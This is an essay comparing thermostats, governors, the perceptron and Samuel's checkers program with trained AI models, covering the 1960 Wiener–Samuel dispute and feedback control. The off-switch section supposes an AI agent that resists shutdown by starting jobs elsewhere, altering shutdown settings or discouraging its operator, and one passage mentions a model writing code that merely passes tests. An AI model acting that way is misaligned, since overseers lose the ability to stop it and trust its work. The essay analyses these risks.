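# Comparing modern AI with earlier automatic machines in the alignment debate

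## The machines compared and how an argument by analogy works

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. People who write about it often reason from older automatic machines. A thermostat holds a temperature that somebody chose, an autopilot holds a course, and a factory line makes engine blocks with hardly any workers. Engineers have long experience of how such machines go wrong and how to stop them. Some writers use that experience as a guide to present AI systems. Others think a system that learns its behaviour from data is too different for that experience to apply.

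Either claim is hard to judge without knowing which machines the writer has in mind, because the older machines work on quite different principles from one another. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) in the 1940s, drew the main distinctions in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers first published in 1950. He separated machines that run through a set pattern from machines that sense the results of their own action. He also described a few machines that changed their whole method of working with experience.

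### Machines that repeat a fixed sequence

Wiener's example is the little figures that dance on top of a music box. Their past movements have practically no influence on their next ones. The clockwork drives the figures and receives no information from them or from the room.

The industrial counterpart is the transfer machine, which carries engine blocks along a row of stations. At each station, clamps hold the block while drills or cutters advance, cut and withdraw. The mechanism then moves every block to the next station. Ford had earlier used a single-station machine that, according to a description quoted in the trade magazine Assembly, drilled 45 holes in a cylinder block at once from four angles. The holes were in the right places because the builder had positioned the drills correctly.

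Such machines did much to shape the public image of automation, the use of machines to carry out and regulate work without continuous human action. Delmar Harder, Ford's vice president of manufacturing, formed the company's first Automation Department in the 1940s, according to CNN (2015). Transfer machines came to dominate American engine plants in the 1940s and 1950s, according to *Automation, Transfer Machinery, and Mass Production in the U.S. Automobile Industry* (2000). When carmakers then began to compete on horsepower, they found that the machines could not handle even minor changes in engine design. In the late 1950s the industry switched to "building-block" automation to regain some flexibility.

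A machine of this kind does what its construction makes it do. If a block arrives crooked, the drills still come down unless the builder has added a device that checks for this.

### Machines that correct themselves

Adding such a device changes the principle, as Wiener explains with the example of a lift. Opening the outer door merely because the lift should have arrived would be dangerous, since the lift may have been delayed and a passenger could step into an empty shaft. The door should open only if the lift is actually there. Wiener uses the term "feedback" for control based on a machine's actual performance rather than its expected performance.

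The classic example is the centrifugal governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the late eighteenth century. As the Open University's *Machines, minds and computers* describes it, two heavy balls hang on arms that turn with the engine's drive shaft, and a linkage joins the arms to the steam valve. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards and the linkage closes the valve a little, so less steam enters and the engine slows. When the engine runs too slowly, the balls sink, the valve opens and the engine speeds up. A household thermostat controls heating in a similar way, with a simple switch. Somebody sets the dial to 20 degrees. When the room falls below that, a contact closes and the heating comes on, and when the room is warm enough, the contact opens again.

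Both devices work by negative feedback, which means they measure the gap between the actual state and the wanted state and act to reduce it. Engineers call the wanted value, 20 degrees in this case, the set point. The governor needs no information about why the engine slowed, because a heavier load and a weaker fire both reduce the speed, and the valve responds to the speed. Feedback can also fail by overcorrecting. Wiener describes a gun whose controls give it an extra push when it lags behind its orders, as it will when the grease is cold. If the push is too hard, the gun overshoots its mark, and the corrections can then grow into wider and wider swings. The mathematics of feedback deals largely with preventing these swings.

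These machines work on different principles, but real factories mix them. CNN describes the machines that Ford installed in its Buffalo stamping plant around 1950 as self-regulating, and the same industry also used transfer lines.

### Machines that changed their own settings

A governor adjusts a valve to correct an engine's speed, but it never changes how it makes those corrections. Wiener used the word "learning" only when information about past performance can "change the general method and pattern of performance". He thought of this as feedback too, but at a higher level, where it acts on a policy instead of a valve.

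Wiener's working example was a telephone exchange. An ordinary exchange of the time used as much equipment for a connection that a caller made three times a day as for one he might never make. Philips, in Holland, had built an exchange that kept a record of past calls and gave frequent connections a more direct route. Wiener also sketched an anti-aircraft gun that would gather statistics on how a target flew and use them to rewrite its own aiming rules. As far as he knew, nobody had yet made one. Ross Ashby's homeostat, a device that rewired itself until it became stable, belongs with these machines, as does the checkers program with which Arthur Samuel of IBM showed that a computer could improve at a game.

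The closest ancestor of present AI systems is the perceptron, built by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. An early version had to tell whether a dot was on the left or right of a card. It multiplied the signal from each point on the card by a number called its weight, added up the results and compared the total with a threshold. Training changed the weights. According to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*, the machine ended up with high weights for one side and low weights for the other, and could then classify dots in new positions.

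Rosenblatt's group then built the idea in hardware as the Mark I Perceptron, and the *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) explains how to run it. The machine had 400 photocells in a square grid, randomly wired to 512 association units. Its weights were physical dials, and *The machine that learned too early* (2026) describes how small electric motors turned them after a wrong answer.

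The *New York Times* headline of 13 July 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" (reprinted in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*), overstates how much the machine did on its own. People chose the training cards, supplied the right answers and fixed the rule by which the weights changed, though nobody chose the final position of each dial.

### How developers train a modern model

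A trained model's behaviour comes from adjusting many numerical parameters using data or reward, whereas an older program followed rules that people wrote by hand. The parameters serve the same purpose as the perceptron's dials. Large models have billions of parameters, stored in computer memory.

To adjust the parameters, developers need a measure of the model's error. They use the loss, a single number that is large when the model's output is far from the output they want, and they try to reduce it with a procedure called gradient descent. For example, suppose a toy model has one parameter, w, and multiplies its input by w. The input is 2 and the right answer is 6.

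1. Run the model. With w at 1, the output is 2.
2. Compute the loss. If the loss is the square of the error, it is (2 − 6)² = 16.
3. Find the slope, meaning how fast the loss changes as w changes. Here it is −16, so a small increase in w lowers the loss.
4. Move w a short way downhill, by subtracting the slope times a small step size. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.
5. Repeat. The output is now 3.6 and the loss has dropped to 5.76. After another round w is 2.28 and the loss is about 2.07, and w goes on creeping towards 3.

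A large model goes through the same cycle, except that each step computes a slope for every parameter and adjusts all the parameters at once, using a different batch of examples each time.

For a language model, the examples are text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. Nobody has to label the examples at this stage, because the text already contains the correct next token.

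A model trained only in this way continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question may well be another question. Developers therefore train it further on human judgements. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method in three steps, starting with the training on text. In the second step, people judge the model's answers, typically by saying which of two they prefer, and a separate model learns to predict those judgements as a score. In the third, the language model produces answers, the separate model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward, and training a model to increase its reward is called reinforcement learning. Reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its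 tests.

Nosrati and colleagues describe the training of a language model as a control loop in which the model is the system under control, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. This description puts modern training in the same category as Watt's governor, and it is already an argument by analogy. It applies only to training, because once a model is in use, developers usually hold its parameters fixed until the next round.

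Developers do not write the model's aims into its parameters at any point in this process. They choose the data, the loss, the people who judge and the questions on which those people judge, and gradient descent finds parameters that do well by those choices. They make much of this selection by trial. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) calls the dominant method in current AI "largely inductive and trial-and-error". Alignment is then the question of whether the trained model pursues what its designers or users intended, which is separate from how capable it is. A model that writes a faulty program because it can do no better lacks skill, but if it could have written a sound program and instead wrote one that merely passes the tests, the failure is one of alignment.

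### What makes an analogy a good argument

An argument by analogy takes two things that are alike in some known ways and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, building on earlier work by John Maynard Keynes, set out a method for analysing such arguments. It compares the two things side by side in a table and sorts their features into three groups: the known likenesses (the positive analogy), the known differences (the negative analogy), and the features of the familiar case that may or may not hold in the other (the neutral analogy).

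Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces Hesse's simplest table, which compares the Earth with the Moon. Both are spheres, but only the Earth has an atmosphere. The question is whether the Moon, like the Earth, has people. Counting similarities and differences gives one point for and one against. Hesse instead considers how the features within each column are related. Supporting human life depends a great deal on having an atmosphere and not at all on being a sphere, so the Moon's lack of an atmosphere is enough to defeat the argument that it has people.

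Her causal condition makes this a general test by requiring the known similarities to be causally relevant to the feature the arguer wants to carry over. She adds that the known differences must not include any essential feature of the familiar case. Physicists once got good results by treating heat as a fluid, but they abandoned the analogy when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

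Critics think the causal condition is too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed metal, but his guess was reasonable. Bartha's alternative requires only some clear connection in the familiar case, causal or otherwise, and no known difference that would break it in the new one. John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any formal scheme will work, including Hesse's and Bartha's, and thinks the argument has to rest on the facts of each case. The dispute matters less for machines because engineers know *why* a governor steadies an engine, so it is fair to ask anyone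 who argues from the governor to name the cause and show that it is present in the AI system.

How much the arguer claims also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion probable from those that only show it to be worth investigating. A comparison with an old factory accident may give good reason to check an AI system for the same fault, but almost no evidence of how likely the fault is.

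### An off switch on a lathe and on an AI agent

One argument by analogy is that people can always stop an AI system because they can switch it off, as they can a lathe. In this example, the system is an AI agent, which is a model connected to software tools that let it run programs, search the web or send messages.

| | Lathe | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | Needs electric power | Runs on computers that need electric power |
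| Known likeness | A person can cut the power | A person can cut the power to a given computer |
| Known difference | One machine in one place | May start programs on other computers |
| Known difference | Has no information about the switch | May have information about the switch, and tools that can affect it |
| Not settled | The operator can always stop it | ? |

The need for power passes Hesse's test. Pressing the lathe's switch breaks the circuit, so the motor stops driving the spindle, which coasts to rest. Cutting the power to a computer likewise ends whatever it was calculating. The analogy therefore supports the modest conclusion that a computer's power switch stops the computation on that machine.

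The comparison with a lathe is not enough to show that an AI agent can always be switched off. The lathe's operator can rely on the switch because only the motor keeps the work going, and because nothing the lathe does affects whether the switch works or whether anyone presses it. Neither condition may hold for an agent with network access. It may have started a job elsewhere that keeps running after the power is cut. Its tools may also let it change the settings on which the shutdown depends, or send the operator a message that discourages pressing the switch. These possibilities don't show that any particular agent would do such things, but they do mean that whether it can be reliably switched off has to be judged from evidence about the agent itself.

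### What a comparison has to answer

The larger comparisons between automatic machines and trained models need the same treatment. For control, this means asking what each system measures, what it adjusts, who sets the value it has to hold, and whether the means of correction still works in conditions nobody tried beforehand.

A thermostat's goal is the temperature set on its dial, which anyone can read and change. Does a trained model have anything that corresponds to the dial, and if so, how would its developers find out whether it is set as they intended?

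A machine may behave in unintended ways because a part broke, because its designer asked for the wrong thing, or because it learned a rule that fits only its training cases. Comparing an old failure with a new one therefore requires identifying the cause of each and asking whether the old remedy would act on the new cause.

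## The 1960 dispute between Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel

In 1960, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued in the journal Science about whether people can lose control of a machine that learns. Wiener published a warning on 6 May, and Samuel, who worked at IBM, replied on 16 September. Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program that Samuel had written. The program learned by adjusting numerical weights, as the perceptron did and modern trained models do, so the dispute is about more than the fixed automation of its day.

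### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, started from an opinion he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People who held this opinion took it to mean that they could interfere with a machine at any time and change what it did, so they made light of the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

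This opinion combines a claim about where a machine's behaviour comes from with a claim about whether people can control it. Someone could agree that all of a machine's behaviour comes from its makers and still doubt that they can always stop it in time. Wiener rejected the whole opinion. He wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous.

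Wiener's argument about control begins with speed. He allowed that people might eventually understand everything a machine does, but the machine may finish its task long before they do, so their criticism comes too late to help. This can happen even with a machine less intelligent than its operator, as long as it works faster. He gave the example of a car that may hit a wall before its driver has seen the wall and reacted.

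Even if the off switch works, the operator of a fast machine may also lack the information needed to decide when to press it. Wiener compared this operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient receives no signals about the position of the limbs and so cannot stand up.

Wiener's example from industry is a bottle factory that somebody has programmed for maximum productivity. The factory turns out bottles as instructed, and the unsold stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Speed matters less here than Wiener's general argument suggests, because an owner who checked the sales figures every week would have had plenty of time to act. What ruins this one is an instruction that left out the need to sell the bottles, together with news that arrived too late. (Delay causes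 trouble in ordinary control loops as well.)

Wiener connected the factory with old stories about wishes. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200. Soon afterwards he learns that factory machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending him £200 in consolation. Wiener called the magic in such stories literal-minded because it grants the wish as worded, without the conditions the person took for granted. He expected similar results from any machine that people cannot easily interfere with once it has started. He wrote that people using such a machine had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose ..." rather than a "colorful imitation" of it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later drew on this sentence for his own account of alignment.

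The sentence applies only when a machine acts too quickly or too irreversibly for anyone to correct it. A badly set thermostat doesn't meet that condition, because the room warms slowly enough for somebody to notice and turn the dial down.

Wiener thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack, and he asked how such a machine could learn. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime anyway. The rules for scoring the games would then define winning for the machine. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the nation's survival to do it.

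Wiener also compared intelligent machines with slaves. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to be useful but completely obedient, and he thought this was impossible. He reasoned that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have ended up directing his master. Wiener concluded that the takeover Butler had foreseen came nearer as machines became more advanced.

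### How the checkers program learned

Samuel described his program in the IBM Journal of Research and Development in July 1959. He had completed the first version that learned in 1955 and demonstrated it on television the following February.

The program looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and scored each position it reached. It then worked backwards to choose its move, on the assumption that the opponent would always pick whatever left the program with the lowest score. It could not work through every possible game. Samuel estimated that this would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of moves and would take 10²¹ centuries even at three choices every billionth of a second.

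The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Each x measures how far the program is ahead of or behind its opponent on one feature of the board, and each w is that feature's weight. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features. The program used 16 of them at a time, adjusted their weights, and replaced features that seemed unimportant with others from the list.

Samuel did not let the program adjust the piece advantage, which compares the two sides' pieces and counts a king as one and a half ordinary men. He regarded this term as part of the definition of the task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and with practice it would have played only "a better and better give-away game".

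To learn, the program needed a way to check its scores. Samuel used the fact that the further ahead the program looked, the less the quality of its scoring mattered. The program saved the score of its current position, made a move and waited for the reply. It then looked ahead from the new position and compared the result with the saved score. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was negative, the earlier score had been too high.

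This example uses invented numbers to show one update in Samuel's procedure with two adjustable features, mobility and control of the centre. Both sides have equal pieces, so the piece advantage is zero. The program has two more possible moves than its opponent but controls three fewer central squares. With weights of 8 and 2, the score is 8 × 2 + 2 × (−3) = 10. At its next turn, the program looks ahead and gets a score of 2, so delta is 2 − 10 = −8.

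For each feature, the program keeps a correlation between −1 and 1 that measures how consistently the feature's contribution has had the same sign as delta. In the early stages, each new case moves the correlation one sixteenth of the way towards 1 if the signs agree, or towards −1 if they differ. In this case delta is negative, so mobility's contribution of +16 disagrees with it and the centre's contribution of −6 agrees.

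| Feature | Program's lead | Old weight | Old correlation | New correlation | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | +2 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 8 |
| Centre | −3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 4 |

The program then uses the correlations to set the weights, giving the maximum, 8 in this example, to the feature with the highest correlation, which is mobility. To find the centre's weight, it divides the highest correlation by the centre's, drops the fraction, raises two to that power, and divides the maximum weight by the result. Before the update, 0.50 ÷ 0.20 was 2.5, which gives 2² = 4, so the centre had a quarter of mobility's weight. After it, 0.41 ÷ 0.25 is about 1.6, which gives 2¹ = 2, so the centre has half. The old position now scores 16 − 12 = 4, much closer to the 2 that came from looking ahead. Gradient descent would calculate the change differently but would also shift weight from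 mobility towards the centre.

In a footnote, Samuel mentioned a loophole in this method. The saved score and the look-ahead score use the same features, so a program could make them agree by relying on features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Delta would then always be zero, and the program would have learned nothing about checkers. The fixed piece advantage closed the loophole because it forced the score to depend on something that matters in the game.

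The program practiced by playing against itself, as Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and adopted Alpha's when Alpha did better. Over the first series of 28 games, play improved from extremely poor to what Samuel called "better-than-average", but the learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Samuel changed the procedure and ran a second series, in which Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost four and drew six, and the weights were much more stable. After 13 or 14 games, the program had detected that many features had started with the wrong sign, so it had been counting advantages as drawbacks or the reverse.

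Samuel wrote that the program could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. Wiener's article gives 10 to 20 hours. An average game had 68 moves, so the first series of games would have taken about 16 hours if every move had used Samuel's usual limit of roughly 30 seconds. The difference doesn't affect the argument, because by both men's figures the program surpassed its programmer within a day of playing time.

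### Samuel's reply

Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He thought they showed originality in their moves and even in the detailed weighting of their strategy.

Samuel disagreed completely. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main passage of his reply. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a version of the sentence in which Samuel contradicts Wiener by name.

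Samuel argued that a machine can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed. Any intentions it seems to have are therefore either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. Subsidiary intentions can include learned preferences. If the checkers program comes to favour mobility, for example, that preference follows from the aim of winning and the rule for changing weights, both of which Samuel supplied. He wrote that anyone who denies that a machine's intentions originate with its programmer must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

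In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener answered the objection that a machine's unexpected intelligence had been built into it by its designer. He agreed that this was true "in one sense", but argued that the designer need not have foreseen all of the machine's new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them all, he should have had no trouble beating his own program, yet according to Wiener it beat him fairly consistently for a considerable period. Wiener added that Samuel was not a checkers expert to begin with, and that after some further instruction and practice Samuel could beat the program again.

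### What the programmer put in

Samuel and Wiener used the words "put in" differently. Samuel counted a result as put in if it followed from the programmer's instructions, while Wiener also required the programmer to have foreseen it. A result can easily follow from the instructions without being foreseen. For example, somebody may write a program to find the thousandth prime number without knowing that the answer is 7,919.

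The weights in the checkers program are similar. Samuel supplied the rules of the game, the list of features, the piece advantage and the method of learning, but not the final weights. The program reversed the starting signs of many features. Samuel could not have chosen the final weights himself, because he did not know what they should be.

Each adjustment to Samuel's program also depended on a position in an actual game, and some of those games were against people, so the adjustments did not come only from him. Wiener pointed out in the same book that a learning machine takes on part of its playing personality from its opponent. A modern language model depends even more on outside material, because its developers did not write most of the text it learns from. Samuel could reply that the program used its opponents' moves only as he had told it to. That would be correct, but it would treat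 supplying a learning rule as putting in everything the rule may later produce from other people's actions. His claim holds on that definition, but it does not show whether the programmer will like the result.

Wiener's argument from the lost games has a weakness, because people can lose to a machine even when they know all its rules and it has learned nothing. Samuel reported that his program played a fairly interesting game before he added any learning. His timings imply that it could examine a few thousand positions in 30 seconds, which no human player could do. The defeats therefore show that Samuel couldn't work out the consequences of his instructions quickly enough at the board. That supports Wiener's point about speed, but it doesn't prove that the machine had learned anything original. The reversed signs are better evidence that it had, because they record a change in how the program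 judged a position.

Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" raises a more serious difficulty for his side, because a subsidiary aim can follow from the programmer's aim as written and still conflict with what the programmer wants. In the bottle factory example, the owner asks for maximum productivity, and the aim of filling another warehouse follows from that. The machine has no will of its own, and no part has broken, so the exception for malfunction does not apply. Samuel's account therefore fits the factory, but it does not protect the owner from an unwanted result.

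Samuel's paper on checkers contains a similar case. If Samuel had reversed the sign of one term, the program would have become steadily better at losing its pieces. Learning would not have corrected the mistake, because the program had no other information about what Samuel wanted.

### Will, slavery and magic

Samuel's denial that machines have a will does damage Wiener's comparison with slavery. A slave has interests before he receives any orders, so an intelligent slave may use his intelligence against his master. Samuel's checkers program had no such interests. The comparison therefore fails Hesse's causal condition, because the program resembles a slave in its intelligence, but a slave rebels because of his own wishes. This gives little reason to expect a checkers program to rebel. Defending the comparison would require showing how such wishes could arise in a machine, which Wiener does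 not attempt in his article.

The remark about genies is less damaging. Wiener used the wishing stories because the magic in them follows the wording of a request regardless of what the person meant. A computer program fits that description better than a genie does. But Wiener weakened his case by including the Arabian Nights story of a fisherman who frees a genie that has vowed to kill him. That genie is hostile rather than literal-minded, so the example makes Samuel's complaint about magic look fairer than it is.

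Samuel's choice between believing in magic and denying human will leaves out the position Wiener needed. A person can accept that a machine is completely mechanical, believe that people are not, and still expect the machine to produce results that nobody foresaw or wanted.

### Losing a game and losing control

Wiener concluded too quickly from the victories of Samuel's checkers program that it had escaped control. Samuel could stop the machine whenever he liked. At frequent intervals it listed its 12 leading features, and he could restore an earlier state by hand if the learning went wrong. He could no longer predict its play, but the only consequence was that he occasionally lost a game.

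Wiener qualified his claim with the words "completely effective", and the qualified claim is enough for his argument when the machine's task is more dangerous than checkers. An operator who cannot predict a machine can still supervise it if there is time to see each result and undo it. With a launch decision there may be no time, and nobody can undo the result. How well the checkers example applies to another task therefore depends on the task's speed and reversibility. Wiener was right to treat lack of time and irreversibility as central, but neither applied to the checkers program.

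Checkers is also unusual in having a clear result. Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* that a machine can learn any task that has an objective test of success. He warned that a clear test would be much harder to find elsewhere, and compared learning without one to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules. The war game illustrates a worse possibility, in which the test is clear but measures the wrong thing.

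### Fixed machines and learning machines

Wiener's examples cover more than one kind of machine, and it is worth separating them before deciding whether his warning is out of date.

| Example | Must the machine learn? | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle factory | No | The order leaves out sales, and the owner finds out six months late |
| Checkers program | Yes | The programmer cannot foresee the play, though the harm is only a lost game |
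| War machine | Yes | The scoring rules differ from what the country wants, and nobody can reverse the result |

The bottle factory example needs only a fixed program, and Wiener had made that part of the argument well before he wrote about learning machines in Science. Freethink describes an essay he drafted for the New York Times in 1949, six years before Samuel completed his first learning program. In it, Wiener predicted that machines would do what people ask, even when people should have asked for something else.

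Wiener also applied his earlier distinction between fixed and learning machines to programs that play games. A trick that has worked once against a program with fixed weights will always work, but it may stop working against a program that examines past games and changes its weights to suit those it won. He wrote that programming a machine to learn in this way removes from the designer's mind "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

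Wiener's central example was a machine that learned, so it would be a mistake to dismiss his warning because a thermostat is too simple to resemble a modern AI system. The differences between Samuel's program and a modern model mostly make the designer's position harder. Samuel's program used 16 adjustable weights at a time, and he had defined every feature himself, so he could read what it had learned. A large model has billions of parameters, and its developers have no list of feature definitions for interpreting them.

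### Samuel's later comments

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He thought it only right that people hand over to machines many problems that still seemed to need human intelligence.

Samuel wrote about Wiener again in 1981, when P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, sent him one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s for comment. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised that paper as level-headed but accused the older Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see his fears prove largely unjustified.

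The years up to 1981 were a weak test of those fears. Samuel himself noted that the automatic factory, as Wiener had imagined it, still did not fully exist. Wiener had also claimed only that a badly chosen purpose leads to disaster if people cannot correct the machine in time, so the good record of computers that people could correct is not evidence against his claim.

In a discarded draft passage, Samuel (1981) complained that people who followed Wiener's view were "flaying the computer for man's failings". His point about responsibility is fair, because if the bottle factory ruins its owner, the fault lies with whoever wrote the instruction, not with the machinery. But Wiener, too, had blamed people who failed to say what they wanted.

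In one passage of the same drafts, Samuel agrees with Wiener. Wiener had written in the paper under review that the machine's dangers came from its being "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from any will of its own. Samuel quoted this and added that the conclusion was still valid. A factory that follows a careless order until its owner is bankrupt would be a good example of what Wiener meant.

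## Feedback control in governors, thermostats and trained models

The owner of Wiener's bottle factory learned about his unsold stock six months late. For a simple controlled machine, engineers can calculate how a delay in information affects it, how strongly it should react and how much error will remain. Several papers from 2026 propose applying the same control theory to AI systems. A room heater is enough to show the mathematics behind the proposal.

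### Why a heater settles at the wrong temperature

A proportional heater, unlike a thermostat with an on-off switch, gives more heat the further the room is below the set point. Suppose the set point is 20 °C, the temperature outside is 0 °C, and the heater supplies 4 units of heat for each degree of error, a number engineers call the gain. The room loses 1 unit of heat for each degree it is warmer than the air outside.

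The room temperature, T, stops changing when the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

4 × (20 − T) = 1 × (T − 0)

This gives T = 16, so the room stays 4 degrees colder than the dial setting even though no part has failed. The heater supplies heat only when there is an error, and only an error of 4 degrees produces the 16 units that the room is losing. If the room reached 20 degrees, the heater would supply nothing and the room would cool again.

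In this example, an engineer can predict the shortfall by dividing the difference between the set point and the outside temperature by one plus the gain. With 0 °C outside, that is 20 ÷ 5 = 4 degrees. On a night of −10 °C it would be 6 degrees. A gain of 19 would reduce the shortfall at 0 °C to 1 degree, but a high gain causes other problems when measurements arrive late.

The usual fix is integral control, which adds up the error over time and supplies extra heat in proportion to the total. As long as the room is below 20 degrees, the total grows and the heat increases. The total stops growing only when the error is zero, and by then it is large enough to maintain the 20 units of heat the room needs. This removes the shortfall even if nobody has measured the outside temperature or the heat loss.

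In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a regulator a "moderator" if it increases a machine's resistance by an amount that depends on the machine's speed. According to the Clerk Maxwell Foundation, a moderator's correction is proportional to the error in speed, as in the heater above, while a governor in Maxwell's stricter sense adds an integral term.

### What delay does

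To see the effect of delay alone, ignore the heat loss and let a controller correct the room at regular steps. At each step it changes the temperature by k times the error it has measured:

next error = error − k × measured error

With k = 1.2, the controller overcorrects slightly. A room that is 10 degrees too cold becomes 2 degrees too warm, then 0.4 degrees too cold, and the error soon disappears. This table shows the very different result when every measurement is one step old. A positive error means too cold, and the room had been 10 degrees too cold for some time before the controller started.

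| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with a fresh measurement | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Error with a measurement one step old | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 |

In the delayed case, the room is already 2 degrees too warm when the controller responds again to the old reading of 10 degrees too cold. It adds another 12 degrees, leaving the room 14 degrees too warm. The swings keep getting wider.

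With fresh measurements, the error shrinks for any k between 0 and 2. With a measurement one step old, k has to stay below 1. The limit falls to about 0.62 for two steps of delay and to about 0.15 for ten. With a one-step delay and a k of 0.5, for example, the errors are 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5 and −1.25, and they continue to shrink toward zero. A controller that uses old measurements therefore has to make small corrections, which remove real errors slowly.

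Maxwell studied when a real governor's corrections die away. He described the machine by an equation whose roots correspond to the ways a disturbance can develop over time. The governor is stable if every root has a negative real part. The University of Illinois' *Feedback Control* quotes him admitting that he could not fully work out the conditions for equations above the third degree. Edward Routh found the general test in 1876, and Adolf Hurwitz independently found an equivalent one in 1895. England already had more than 75,000 governors when Maxwell published, so working governors were common before anyone had a general theory of their stability. Present AI systems lack such a theory, but this alone does not set them apart from older machines.

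Delay can affect the people who oversee an AI system in much the same way. Suppose users complain that a chat model refuses too many harmless requests, but their complaints concern last month's version and the developers have already corrected the problem. If the developers treat the complaints as current and make the same correction again, the model may start answering requests that it should refuse. Complaints about those answers will arrive a month later, when the developers may have changed the model again.

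Unlike the simple controller, the developers can record which version each complaint is about and allow for the corrections they have already made. This works only if they can predict the effects of those corrections, which for a trained model usually means testing it. The equation also assumes that a later correction can undo an earlier error, whereas Wiener's warning about fast machines concerned cases in which it can't.

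Another remedy is to measure the cause of an error before the error occurs. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrated this with a cow. A centre in its brain increases heat production when the blood gets colder, but the blood has to cool first. Sensors in the skin detect cold air earlier, so in an icy wind the temperature in the brain rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby called control by error alone "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some variation always remains. The criticism applies even to a heater with integral control, which removes a steady error only after the room has been cold for a while. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the skin sensors would be a check on each proposed action before the agent carries it out, in addition to a review of the results.

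### Where the loops are in modern AI

People who call an AI system a feedback loop may mean its training, its work on a task or its supervision by humans. These loops measure and adjust different things and can run at very different speeds.

| Loop | What it measures | What it adjusts | Who or what sets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | Room temperature | Heat | The person who turns the dial |
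| Training | Loss or reward | The model's parameters | Developers, through the data and the reward |
| Agent at work | Results of its actions, such as error messages | Its next action | The instructions it has received |
| People correcting the system | Tests, logs and complaints | Instructions, permissions and further training | Developers, users and the organisations they work for |

The mathematics of the heater carries over most exactly to training. In the toy model that multiplies its input by w, the right value of w was 3. With a step size of 0.05, the distance from that value shrank from 2 to 1.2 and then to 0.72. The loss in this example is quadratic and its slope is 8 × (w − 3), which gives:

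next distance = distance − (8 × step size) × distance

This is the controller's equation with k equal to 8 times the step size. Since k must stay below 2, the step size must stay below 0.25. With a step size of 0.3, w goes from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.92, then to about 8.5, and training never settles. In a model with many parameters, the loss is steeper in some directions than in others, and the steepest direction sets the limit on the step size. Most real losses are not quadratic, so the condition is only a guide to what happens close to a minimum.

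The condition does not depend on whether anyone wants the learned behaviour. If someone had typed 8 instead of 6 as the right answer in the toy data, gradient descent would have taken w to 4 just as smoothly, with the same limit on the step size. Similarly, the heater would hold 30 degrees as steadily as 20 if somebody turned the dial too far. Anyone in the room would soon notice 30 degrees, but a mistake in what a large model learned may show only in situations that nobody has tested.

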